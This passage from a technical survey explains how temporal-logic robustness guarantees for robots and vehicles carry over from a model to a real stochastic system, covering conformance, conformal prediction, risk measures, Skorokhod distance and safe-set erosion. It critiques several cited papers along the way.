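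Some safety rules are explicitly about accumulated time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard for connecting generators to the power grid, which lets the voltage exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for a total of at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. Ordinary STL cannot express this, so the paper adds an operator that requires a formula to hold for at least a given total time within a window. Brief but frequent episodes of low blood sugar in a patient with an artificial pancreas pose the same problem.

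Robustness over sampled times also does not account for the moments between samples. The five-step table would look the same if the robot had touched the wall between steps 3 and 4 and backed away. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions on the sampling and the system's dynamics that ensure the signal cannot move further between samples than its robustness allows.

Finally, a minimum over different atoms compares quantities in different units. Singh and Saha specify a hopping robot's forward position, height and angle in one formula. At the first step the margins are −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, and the minimum compares metres directly with radians. Chevallier and colleagues combine a speed limit with positions in a room in their case study, and their recursive rule for "always" also compares margins with the start of the remaining time window, which is in seconds. Changing units can change which atom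 determines the result without changing whether the formula is true. If the atoms are signed distances, whoever defines the metric $d$ still has to decide how many metres per second count as much as one metre.

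## Carrying a robustness guarantee from one stochastic system to another

The Lipschitz bound on robustness compares one trajectory of the model with one trajectory of the real system. Most real systems are random, so a guarantee for the model usually comes with a probability, such as "robustness is at least 5 cm in 97% of runs". Qin and colleagues carry such guarantees to a second system by bounding the probability that the two systems' trajectories are far apart.

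### Stochastic conformance and the transfer theorem

Both systems receive the same random input, which can include the starting position, an unknown mass or a disturbance. Let $Y_1$ be the first system's trajectory, $Y_2$ the second's, and $d(Y_1,Y_2)$ the largest distance between them at any one time. The systems are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-conformant if

$$P\big(d(Y_1,Y_2)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

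The transfer theorem says that for conformant systems,

$$P\big(\rho(Y_1)\ge c\big)\ge 1-\delta' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(\rho(Y_2)\ge c-\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta-\delta'.$$

The proof applies the union bound to two bad events. The trajectories are more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at most $\delta$, and the first system's robustness is below $c$ with probability at most $\delta'$. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most $\delta+\delta'$, so with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$ neither happens. The Lipschitz bound then gives $\rho(Y_2)\ge\rho(Y_1)-d(Y_1,Y_2)\ge c-\varepsilon$. The two events may depend on each other in any way, and the systems can have any dynamics.

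Suppose the robot on the track has robustness of at least 5 cm in 97% of model runs, and the real trajectory stays within 4 cm of the model's in 98% of runs. Then the real robot has robustness of at least 1 cm in at least 95% of runs, so it avoids the wall and reaches its goal at least that often. If the bound on the distance between trajectories is 6 cm instead, the theorem guarantees only a robustness of at least −1 cm, so the robot could succeed or fail.

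The original yes-or-no property therefore transfers only if $c$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. When it does, the final guarantee is about that property itself, and robustness is used only in the proof. The transfer weakens the guarantee because it adds $\delta$ to the failure probability and does not count model runs that succeed with a margin below $\varepsilon$.

The theorem also works with the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the two trajectory distributions. The best coupling makes the systems $(\varepsilon, W/\varepsilon)$-conformant for every $\varepsilon$, by the same averaging argument as for the stopping robot.

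### Estimating the distance from paired runs

To find $\varepsilon$, Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds the next error using the ranks of past errors. They run both systems $k$ times in pairs, compute the distance for each pair, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ is the distance at position

$$p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

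For $k=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is the 951st smallest distance. The method works because a new pair from the same source is equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It ranks among the first $p$ with probability $p/(k+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$. If $p$ is larger than $k$, the estimate is infinite, so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 pairs.

The probability is taken over the draw of the calibration pairs as well as the new pair, so the true coverage can be lower than $1-\delta$ after an unlucky draw. With 1,000 pairs and a 95% target, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 0.7 percentage points, and it is larger with fewer pairs. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, with 100 pairs and an 80% target, the estimate covered 76% of new pairs.

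A stronger definition covers inputs that an attacker or user might choose. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for all inputs at once. Qin and colleagues estimate this $\varepsilon$ by running the conformal method at each point of a grid of inputs, taking the largest result, and adding a Lipschitz term for inputs between grid points.

The proof has a gap because it establishes the bound for each input separately and then asserts it for all inputs together. For example, each of 20 inputs could produce a large distance in its own separate 5% of random outcomes. Every input would then meet the 95% target, but in every outcome some input would fail. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of grid points would repair this step. The Lipschitz term has a similar problem, because the method bounds the next sampled ratio rather than the largest possible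 one.

### A simulated car and three other tests

The main experiment uses a Dubins car, a vehicle modeled as a point that moves in the direction it faces. The car turns one way for 25 steps and the other way for 25, with random noise in its position. The two systems use different feedback controllers for the speed, and the car must pass through a sequence of 50 regions on time. The estimates of $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=0.05$ are given below, along with the definition of the Skorokhod distance, which allows for differences in timing.

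| Distance between trajectories | 50 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance at equal times | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Skorokhod distance | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.662 |

The first car's robustness was at least about 0.30 with probability 0.95. Subtracting 0.71 gives −0.41, so the theorem can't establish that the second car meets the requirement. Accepting $\delta=0.2$ lowers $\varepsilon$ only to about 0.60, still twice the first car's margin. But when Qin and colleagues applied conformal prediction directly to the second car's robustness, they got a lower bound of 0.11, so the second car usually does meet the requirement and the transferred bound is too weak to show it.

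One reason is that $d$ is the largest deviation at any time and in any direction, while robustness depends on the worst moment for the formula. Here the robustness bound fell by about 0.19, roughly a quarter of $\varepsilon$, from one car to the other.

The other tests compare two sets of controller gains for an F-16 aircraft, two learned lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, and two controllers for a spacecraft docking manoeuvre. The values of $\varepsilon$ were 200, 1.88 and 0.18, respectively. Qin and colleagues report that the transferred bounds held in all or nearly all test runs, although a bound that holds can still be too low to certify anything.

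The CARLA guarantee certainly fails to transfer. The car must always stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre, and its starting offset is uniform between −1 and 1. In 5% of runs the car starts more than 0.95 from the centre, so no controller can guarantee a robustness above 1.30 with probability 0.95, and 1.30 is less than $\varepsilon$.

The practical benefit of the transfer theorem is also unclear, because estimating $\varepsilon$ already requires runs of the second system, and those runs give a direct estimate of its robustness, as they did for the second car. With $k$ pairs, $\delta$ can't be smaller than $1/(k+1)$, so the theorem can't certify rarer failures than direct testing can.

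Conformance is more useful when there are many formulas. By the union bound, ten direct guarantees at 95% guarantee only a 50% probability that all ten formulas hold. With conformance, the event that the trajectories are far apart, which has probability at most 0.05, counts only once. If model runs, which take little compute, establish each formula with a sufficient margin at 99.9%, all ten hold on the second system with probability at least $1-0.05-0.01=0.94$.

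### The choice of coupling

Conformance depends on how one pairs the runs as well as on the two distributions. Qin and colleagues use two examples to argue that conformance measures closeness better than divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

In the paper's first example, one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs $\varepsilon$. The distance between them is $\varepsilon$ in every run, so they are conformant with $\delta=0$, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. This is the same situation as the stopping robot's, and it is a good reason to avoid such divergences here. The paper also lists the Wasserstein distance as unsuitable, but it doesn't have this problem, since it equals $\varepsilon$.

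In their second example, both outputs are uniform on $[0,a]$ and independent of each other. The divergence is zero, but

$$P(|Y_1-Y_2|\le\varepsilon)=\frac{2\varepsilon}{a}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{a^2}.$$

For $a=1$ m and $\varepsilon=5$ cm, the probability is below 10%. For transferring safety, the fault lies in how the two systems' random draws are paired, although Qin and colleagues attribute it to the divergence. Systems with the same distribution satisfy every formula with the same probability. If both systems use the same random draw, $Y_1=Y_2$ in every run, and the theorem transfers the guarantee with no loss.

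An engineer can choose the coupling freely, because the theorem's premise concerns only the distribution of $Y_1$ and its conclusion only the distribution of $Y_2$. The pairing matters only inside the proof. By Strassen's theorem, the smallest $\delta$ that any coupling achieves for a given $\varepsilon$ is

$$\sup_A\big[P(Y_1\in A)-P(Y_2\in A^{\varepsilon})\big],$$

where $A$ ranges over closed sets of trajectories and $A^\varepsilon$ contains every trajectory within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. With the best coupling, conformance therefore depends only on the two distributions.

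Good couplings are easier to arrange between two simulators because they can share random seeds. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* notes that this may be impossible between a simulator and a physical system. An engineer can place a real robot at the simulated starting point but can't make its wheels slip at the simulated moments. Unmatched noise increases $\varepsilon$, even if the simulator reproduces the noise distribution exactly.

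### Risk measures of robustness

A probability of success doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one. A risk measure $R$ summarizes a random cost in one number, and can give more weight to bad outcomes. Lindemann and colleagues apply $R$ to the cost $-\rho$, so a negative risk is good. One common choice is the value-at-risk at level $\beta$, $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$, which is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $\beta$. Another is the conditional value-at-risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta$, which is the average cost over the worst $1-\beta$ fraction of outcomes.

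Qin and colleagues prove that

$$R(-\rho(Y_2))\ \le\ R(-\rho(Y_1))+R(d(Y_1,Y_2))$$

for any risk measure that is monotone (a cost that is never lower has no lower risk) and subadditive (the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks). The Lipschitz bound gives $-\rho(Y_2)\le-\rho(Y_1)+d(Y_1,Y_2)$ in every run, monotonicity preserves the inequality, and subadditivity splits the right side. For Lipschitz constants other than 1, the risk measure must also scale in proportion to the cost.

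Conditional value-at-risk meets these conditions. It is never below the value-at-risk at the same level, so if the right side is negative at level $\beta$, the formula holds on the second system with probability at least $\beta$.

Qin and colleagues state that value-at-risk is subadditive too, which is false in general. Suppose the model's robustness is 0.1 in 96% of runs and −1 in the other 4%. The real trajectory matches the model's except in a separate 4% of runs, where the two are 1 apart and the real system's robustness is −0.9. At level 0.95, the model's value-at-risk is −0.1 and the distance's is 0, so subadditivity would make the real system's value-at-risk at most −0.1. But the real system fails in 8% of runs, and its value-at-risk is 0.9. The transfer theorem avoids this error by adding the failure probabilities as well as the margins.

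For conditional value-at-risk, the bounds were correct in all four tests, but too large to certify safety.

| System | Risk of the first system | Risk of the distance | Bound for the second system | Measured risk of the second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| CARLA | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| Spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

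The F-16 row shows how conservative the method can be. Changing the gains moved the trajectories far apart but left the measured risk unchanged. In CARLA, the second controller has high tail risk, so no valid method could have certified it at this level.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* gives another bound, for systems with neural network controllers when the noise changes. If the trajectories differ by at most $\Delta$ in every run, the risk rises by at most $\Delta$. This version requires only that adding a constant to the cost adds the same constant to the risk. It doesn't need subadditivity, so it is valid for value-at-risk.

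The paper derives $\Delta$ from the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the sensors and the network. The error bound follows a recursion of the form

$$\Delta(t+1)=a\,\Delta(t)+b,\qquad \Delta(0)=0,$$

where $a$ says how much one step can amplify an existing error and $b$ is the most that new noise can add. With $b=1$ mm and $a=1.1$, the bound after 50 steps is 1.16 m. With $a=0.9$, it never exceeds 1 cm. A controller that makes nearby trajectories converge is therefore valuable for transfer, and the paper uses a stability condition of this kind (incremental input-to-state stability) to get a bound that doesn't grow with time.

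For a small autonomous racing car in a hallway, the researchers measured the trajectory differences instead. They trained six controllers with an idealized laser sensor, then tested them with two other sensor models, one that randomly loses rays and one that a neural network learned from real data. At the 0.9 level, the value-at-risk of all six was negative with the idealized sensor and positive with the other two. The controller with the lowest risk under the idealized sensor had the highest risk under the learned one.

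The authors then bounded the risk under the learned sensor model by adding the risk of the trajectory difference to the risk with lost rays. For value-at-risk, the bounds ranged from 0.81 to 2.02, while the measured risks were between 0.05 and 0.12. Their theorem requires subadditivity, which value-at-risk lacks, so it doesn't justify these bounds, although they turned out to be correct. For conditional value-at-risk, to which the theorem does apply, the bounds were 1.63 to 2.53 and the measured risks 0.10 to 0.18. The bounds for both measures correctly identified the two safest controllers, so they were somewhat useful for ranking. To guarantee a ranking, two controllers' risks on the model must differ by at least $2\Delta$, because one's risk can rise by $\Delta$ while the other's falls by $\Delta$.

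### Expected robustness and the probability of success

The duality inequality offers a simpler transfer that needs no calibrated quantile. It bounds the difference in mean robustness by the Wasserstein distance between the two trajectory distributions, but it has the same weakness as the mean signed distance. If robustness is −0.1 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1, its mean is $-0.09+1=0.91$, although the property holds only 10% of the time. Even an exact transfer of the mean wouldn't show how often the property fails.

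Mean robustness gives a lower bound on the probability that the formula holds only if robustness has a known upper limit $M$. Since $\rho$ is at most $M$ when the formula holds and at most 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}[\rho]\le M\,P(\rho>0)$, so the formula holds with probability at least $\mathbb{E}[\rho]/M$. In the example this gives $0.91/10$, or 9.1%, close to the true value of 10%. A 95% guarantee would need a mean of at least $0.95M$, which few systems achieve.

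Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, point out that average robustness can be large even when the probability of satisfaction is small. They split the average according to whether the formula holds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=P(\varphi)\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\mid\rho>0]+(1-P(\varphi))\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\mid\rho<0],$$

assuming that robustness is never exactly zero. One of their examples is a chemical reaction network in which the number of molecules settles at either a high or a low level. The formula says that the number soon rises above 300 and stays there for a while. It holds in about 46% of simulated runs, with an average robustness of 170 when it holds and −240 when it fails. The overall average is −53, which describes neither group.

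The probability also leaves out information. Bartocci and colleagues explain that a system hovering around 300 could satisfy the formula equally often without having two separate levels, so they use the probability together with the conditional averages when tuning a system. For a safety guarantee, the probability has to come first, because a large margin in successful runs doesn't make up for failures in others.

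### Small delays and large distances

If a robot follows its model's path exactly at 2 m/s but runs 0.1 s late, the pointwise distance between their trajectories is 20 cm. If the trajectory includes a quantity that jumps, such as a gear number, even a microsecond's delay produces a distance equal to the full jump. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, note that irregular timing in a component or a different numerical solver can make two nearly identical models look far apart for this reason.

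They use the Skorokhod metric, which lets one stretch or compress a trajectory's time axis before comparing values. A retiming $r$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps one run's time interval onto the other's. The distance is

$$d_S(x,y)=\inf_r\ \max\Big(\sup_t|r(t)-t|,\ \sup_t d\big(x(t),y(r(t))\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the largest change in timing, and the second is the largest difference in value that remains after retiming. For the late robot, retiming by 0.1 s removes the difference in value, so the distance is at most 0.1 if one second has the same weight as one metre. Engineers can choose other weights.

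For trajectories made of straight segments, checking whether the distance is below a threshold takes time proportional to the product of the two numbers of segments. If each segment can match only nearby ones, the time grows linearly. Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool that searches for inputs on which two models differ most. In one test, two models that differed only in their numerical solver drifted far enough apart to violate a requirement on settling time. Such a search can't prove that it has found the largest difference.

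A small Skorokhod distance doesn't always mean a small change in robustness. Qin and colleagues show that if trajectories move no faster than $K$, then

$$|\rho(x)-\rho(y)|\le(1+K)\,d_S(x,y).$$

The proof first shows that the pointwise distance is at most $(1+K)\,d_S$, because undoing a retiming of size $d_S$ can move a value by at most $K\,d_S$. The new bound is therefore never better than the one that uses pointwise distance directly, so the lower Skorokhod figures for the Dubins car don't improve its guarantee.

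The metric helps when the formula has no deadlines, meaning that every time window runs to the end of the trajectory. Retiming preserves a trajectory's values and their order, so it doesn't change the minima and maxima that define robustness. Robustness then changes by at most $d_S$, regardless of how fast the system moves. This bound applies to "never touch the wall" and "reach the goal before touching the wall" over a whole run, provided the wall and the goal don't move.

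For formulas with deadlines, Deshmukh and colleagues relax the requirement instead. If a trajectory satisfies a formula, any trajectory within $\varepsilon$ of it in the Skorokhod metric satisfies a formula with the same logical structure but looser conditions on values and times. For example, "reach the goal by 4 seconds" becomes "come within $\varepsilon$ of the goal by $4+\varepsilon$ seconds". To guarantee the original requirement on the real system, an engineer must prove a correspondingly stricter one on the model.

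### Margins in space and time together

Two vehicles at a junction can be late by different amounts, which a single retiming of the whole system does not capture. Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, define robustness as the largest time shift that does not change whether a requirement holds. The synchronous version shifts all components equally, while the asynchronous version lets each shift separately. In their example, two oscillating signals must stay within 1 of each other from step 145 to step 155. They can shift together by 12 steps in either direction, but separately by only 3.

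This time margin transfers in much the same way as the spatial one. A shift of at most $\tau$ steps reduces the margin by at most $\tau$, and the paper proves that the corresponding risk increases by at most the largest timing error. The asynchronous margin takes more computation than the synchronous one, because checking shifts of up to $r$ steps in $n$ components can require $(2r+1)^n$ shifted trajectories instead of $2r+1$.

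Separate margins for position and timing don't determine which combinations of errors are safe. Suppose a car moving at 1 m/s must be clear of a junction from 5 s onwards, and the model predicts that it will be 2 m clear at 5 s. The car can be 2 m out of position or 2 s late, but not both. A position error $\Delta_X$ in metres and a delay $\Delta_T$ in seconds are safe together only if $\Delta_X+\Delta_T\le2$.

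Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, replace the single number with a trade-off curve. They define the set of pairs $(\Delta_X,\Delta_T)$ for which the formula remains true under every combination of spatial errors up to $\Delta_X$ and time shifts up to $\Delta_T$, then keep the pairs in which neither value can increase without reducing the other. They reject treating time as another spatial dimension because the effect of a delay depends on how fast the signal changes, so a one-second delay is far more dangerous for a fast car than for a parked one.

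Computing the exact curve is hard for a long formula, so Schön and Lindemann approximate it from the formula's parts. For "and", they keep the error pairs that are safe for both parts, and for "or", the pairs that are safe for at least one. Every pair on the resulting curve is safe, though the method can miss some safe pairs.

The test case is a simulated F-16 flight that must avoid a no-fly zone, leave a corridor by a deadline and climb within a time window. The climb limits the acceptable spatial error for time shifts below about 30 steps, and the deadline for leaving the corridor limits it for larger shifts. Classical robustness covers only the case with no time shift, so it would identify only the climb as a limit.

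Schön and Lindemann mention conformance testing as related work but don't transfer guarantees between stochastic systems. The union-bound argument would still work with their sets. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real trajectory differs from the model's by time shifts of at most $\tau$ and a remaining spatial error of at most $\varepsilon$. If the pair $(\varepsilon,\tau)$ is safe for the model's trajectory with probability at least $1-\delta'$, the real system satisfies the formula with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$. Their time shifts are constant over a run, so if a delay grows as the robot drives, the part that a constant shift can't remove counts as spatial error.

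## Shrinking the safe set to absorb model error

The transfer theorem for conformant systems subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the margin that the model achieves. An engineer can instead build $\varepsilon$ into the requirement by enlarging the unsafe set and shrinking the target before checking the model. The check is then an ordinary yes-or-no one, and a "yes" already allows for the model's error.

### Erosion and enlargement

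Let $d(x,U)$ be the distance from a state $x$ to the nearest unsafe state, and $d(x,K^c)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest state outside the target $K$. The enlarged unsafe set and the eroded target are

$$U^{\varepsilon}=\{x : d(x,U)<\varepsilon\},\qquad K_{\varepsilon}=\{x : d(x,K^c)\ge\varepsilon\}.$$

The eroded safe set contains every state outside $U^\varepsilon$, so enlarging the unsafe set and eroding the safe set are the same operation.

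Suppose a model trajectory stays outside $U^\varepsilon$, and the real trajectory is always less than $\varepsilon$ away from it. At each step, with $x$ the model's state and $y$ the real one, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(y,U)\ \ge\ d(x,U)-d(x,y)\ >\ \varepsilon-\varepsilon\ =\ 0,$$

so the real state is safe. The target works in a similar way. If $x$ lies in $K_\varepsilon$, every state outside $K$ is at least $\varepsilon$ from $x$, and $y$ is closer than that, so $y$ lies in $K$. A model trajectory that reaches $K_\varepsilon$ without first entering $U^\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees that the real system reaches $K$ without first entering $U$. The argument uses no Lipschitz function and no probabilities, and its conclusion concerns the original sets.

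The error must be strictly less than $\varepsilon$. Maity and Baras (2018), in *Event-Triggered Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints*, define contraction and expansion with open balls and state the result for errors up to and including $\varepsilon$, but the result fails when the error equals $\varepsilon$. For example, a robot that stops exactly 5 cm from a wall is outside the wall's 5 cm expansion, but an error of exactly 5 cm makes it touch the wall. A slightly larger margin prevents this.

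Engineers can also choose $\varepsilon$ first and then design a controller that keeps the error below it. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues control the acceleration of a robot with second-order dynamics so that it tracks a simpler model whose inputs set its velocity. The tracking error has a known bound, so they can plan for the simpler model with a tightened version of the task. Maity and Baras use the same approach for a controller that reads its sensors only occasionally, to save communication. They design a controller with continuous feedback for the tightened task, then time the sensor readings so that the actual trajectory stays within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal one. Their proof assumes that small deviations from the ideal trajectory decay exponentially.

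### Tightening a formula region by region

For "always stay safe", staying outside $U^\varepsilon$ means having robustness of at least $\varepsilon$. Maity and Baras first rewrite a formula with several regions so that negations apply only to single regions. They then shrink each region that the trajectory must visit and expand each region that it must avoid.

Yu, Lee and Bae, in *STLmc*, give recursive rules that don't require this rewriting. Their tool checks STL formulas on hybrid automata, which are models that combine continuous motion with switches between modes. The $\varepsilon$-strengthening $\varphi^{+\varepsilon}$ makes a formula harder to satisfy, and the $\varepsilon$-weakening $\varphi^{-\varepsilon}$ makes it easier:

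| Formula | Strengthened by $\varepsilon$ | Weakened by $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x)\ge 0$ | $f(x)\ge\varepsilon$ | $f(x)\ge-\varepsilon$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\neg(\varphi^{-\varepsilon})$ | $\neg(\varphi^{+\varepsilon})$ |
| $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_1^{+\varepsilon}\wedge\varphi_2^{+\varepsilon}$ | $\varphi_1^{-\varepsilon}\wedge\varphi_2^{-\varepsilon}$ |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathcal U_I\,\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_1^{+\varepsilon}\,\mathcal U_I\,\varphi_2^{+\varepsilon}$ | $\varphi_1^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathcal U_I\,\varphi_2^{-\varepsilon}$ |

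The paper's definition gives the first row the opposite sign, but its proofs use the version above. Negation swaps the two operations, because making "not in the wall" harder to satisfy means making "in the wall" easier. The time windows $I$ do not change, so the tightening covers errors in value but not in timing.

Yu and colleagues prove by induction on the formula that a trajectory has robustness at least $\varepsilon$ if it satisfies $\varphi^{+\varepsilon}$, and at most $\varepsilon$ if it doesn't. Checking whether a trajectory satisfies the strengthened formula therefore gives the same answer as comparing its robustness with $\varepsilon$, except possibly when the two are equal.

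The robot on the track must avoid the wall at 1 m and reach the strip between 0.80 m and 0.94 m. Its five-step run ends at 0.85 m and then 0.90 m, and has robustness 0.05.

| $\varepsilon$ | Wall starts at | Goal strip | Does the run satisfy the tightened task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.96 m | 0.84 to 0.90 m | yes |
| 5 cm | 0.95 m | 0.85 to 0.89 m | yes, on the edge of the strip |
| 6 cm | 0.94 m | 0.86 to 0.88 m | no |
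| 8 cm | 0.92 m | empty | no, and no other run can |

The goal disappears once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 7 cm, half its width. In general, a region becomes empty when $\varepsilon$ exceeds the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it.

Yu and colleagues give an example with two connected rooms at temperatures $x_0$ and $x_1$. One requirement is that whenever $x_0-x_1\ge4$ between 2 and 4 seconds, the difference must fall to $-3$ or below at some time between 3 and 10 seconds later. Strengthening this requirement by 2 changes the condition to $x_0-x_1\ge2$, which covers more situations, and the required response to $x_0-x_1\le-5$, which is harder to meet.

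The threshold applies to the value of the predicate function, which here is the difference between room temperatures. If each temperature can be off by just under 1 degree, the difference can be off by almost 2, so a threshold of 2 is enough. For a predicate function with Lipschitz constant $L$, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the state requires a threshold of $L\varepsilon$.

The tool found a counterexample to this strengthened formula in about 15 seconds. With a threshold of 0.5, it verified another requirement on the same rooms in 819 seconds. This check covers every trajectory of the automaton that lasts up to 25 seconds and has at most five mode switches or changes in a subformula's truth value, whereas simulation covers only the sampled trajectories. Applying the result to the real rooms also requires a bound on the difference between them and the automaton.

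### Bounding the distance with a stochastic simulation function

Julius and Pappas (2009), in *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, give such a bound for systems with random noise and random jumps. They compare a complex system with an abstraction, a simpler model that might have fewer state variables or no noise. They couple the two systems by giving both the same noise and making them jump at the same times. Let $x$ and $\hat x$ be their states, and $y$ and $\hat y$ the outputs that matter for safety.

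A stochastic simulation function $V(x,\hat x)$ is a non-negative function that is never less than the squared distance between the outputs, $V(x,\hat x)\ge\|y-\hat y\|^2$. It is also a supermartingale, meaning that its expected future value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than its current value.

The expected value doesn't grow, so $V$ is unlikely ever to become much larger than its starting value $V_0$. Let $p$ be the probability that $V$ ever reaches a level $c$, and stop the process the first time it does. The expected value at stopping is still at most $V_0$. It is also at least $pc$, since $V$ is never negative and equals at least $c$ with probability $p$. Therefore $p\le V_0/c$. Setting $c=r^2$ gives

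$$P\Big(\sup_{t\ge0}\|y_t-\hat y_t\|\ \ge\ r\Big)\ \le\ \frac{V_0}{r^2}.$$

This bound covers the whole future. If the outputs never get as far as $r$ apart, the real system can enter $U$ only when the abstraction enters $U^r$, so the union bound gives

$$P(\text{real system enters }U)\ \le\ P(\text{abstraction enters }U^{r})+\frac{V_0}{r^2}.$$

Julius and Pappas prove this inequality for a general class of systems. If $V_0$ is 1 cm², a margin of 5 cm adds 4 percentage points to the failure bound, 10 cm adds 1 point, and 20 cm adds a quarter of a point. Doubling the margin divides the added probability by four, but it also makes the abstraction more likely to enter the enlarged set. An engineer can therefore try several values of $r$ and keep the one that gives the lowest total.

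The difficult part is finding $V$. For linear systems, Julius and Pappas look for a quadratic function $V=z^\top Qz$, where $z$ stacks the two states. Let the matrices $A$, $F$ and $R$ describe the combined system's drift, noise and jumps, let $\nu$ be the average number of jumps per second, and let $Cz=y-\hat y$. The two properties hold if

$$Q\succeq C^\top C,\qquad QA+A^\top Q+F^\top QF+\nu\,(QR+R^\top Q+R^\top QR)\preceq0.$$

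Here $\succeq$ compares the quadratic forms that the matrices define. The left side of the second condition gives the expected rate of change of $V$. The terms in $A$ come from the drift, the term in $F$ from the noise and the terms in $R$ from the jumps. Both conditions are linear in $Q$, so standard optimization software can solve them. The general theory also allows an unknown disturbance input, but the method for computing $V$ leaves it out.

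### How tight the bound is in practice

Julius and Pappas test the method on a linear system with six state variables and two outputs. Jumps occur every two seconds on average and multiply the state by 1.7. They build three abstractions, each omitting either two state variables, the continuous noise or the jumps, and for each they compute a bound that the output error should stay within with 75% probability. They describe the bounds as not very tight but of the right order of magnitude.

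Prandini, Garatti and Vignali (2014), in *Performance assessment and design of abstracted models for stochastic hybrid systems*, measured how loose the error bound was by drawing random initial states and counting how often the error exceeded the bound over 10 seconds. They computed a second bound by simulating the system and the abstraction together up to 91,786 times and fitting the smallest bound that about 22% of the runs exceeded. Both methods allow at most 25% of runs to exceed the bound.

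| What the abstraction leaves out | Average squared bound, simulation function | Runs above it | Average squared bound, sampling | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 10.13 | 4.0% | 2.59 | 22.2% |
| Continuous noise | 19.77 | 10.7% | 7.45 | 22.2% |
| Jumps | 15.63 | 13.2% | 6.20 | 22.4% |

For the first abstraction, the simulation function allows 25% of runs to exceed the bound, but only 4% do. The squared bound of 10.13 gives a margin of about 3.2. This is larger than the outputs' typical initial distance from zero, which is about 2.6 when calculated from the system's output matrix. Reducing the allowed 25% to 5% would multiply the squared bound by five and raise the margin to about 7.1.

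The sampling method gives about half that margin, 1.6, for the first abstraction. However, it covers only a fixed horizon, and its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty, because the sampled simulations could be unrepresentative. This is a minor concern at the confidence level used, $1-10^{-10}$. The simulation function covers all future times and needs no simulated runs, but it requires a mathematical model of the real system. Prandini and colleagues also let the margin depend on the starting state, so they don't have to use the worst state's margin for every state.

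The method did better in Julius and Pappas's other example, where they used a single mode to approximate an oscillator that switches randomly between 21 modes of gradually increasing frequency. The 90% bounds looked fairly tight in ten simulated runs, and the error grew as the ratio of the highest frequency to the lowest rose from 1.1 to 1.4. Later work applies the idea to other systems. *Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) uses the same enlarged unsafe set in discrete time, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes simulation functions between a stochastic system and a finite model of it.

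### A margin for every outcome

The simulation function leaves a small probability that the two systems drift far apart. This probability becomes zero if we assume that no outcome moves further than some distance $\beta$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the smallest $\beta$ for which some coupling keeps paired outcomes within $\beta$ of each other with probability one.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* uses this distance in a safety filter called DRS-gatekeeper. A safety filter lets a fast but unverified policy control the system and replaces its actions when they become too risky. DRS-gatekeeper replaces them with the actions of a backup policy, which steers the system into a region where it can remain safe. At each time step, the filter searches for the latest moment it could switch to the backup policy and still keep the system safe enough.

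For a given switching time, let $w$ be all the random noise over the planning horizon, including errors in the perceived position of obstacles. The safety function $H(w)$ is the smaller of two numbers, the lowest safety margin along the resulting trajectory and the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the backup region. The plan fails when $H(w)<0$. Let $\hat P$ be the nominal noise distribution that the simulator uses, $Q$ any distribution within $\beta$ of it, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of $H$. Then

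$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\beta} Q\big(H(w)<0\big)\ \le\ \hat P\big(H(w)\le L\beta\big).$$

To prove this, take a coupling that pairs each real outcome $w$ with a simulated outcome $w'$ at most $\beta$ away. If $w$ causes a failure, then

$$H(w')\ \le\ H(w)+L\,\|w-w'\|\ <\ L\beta.$$

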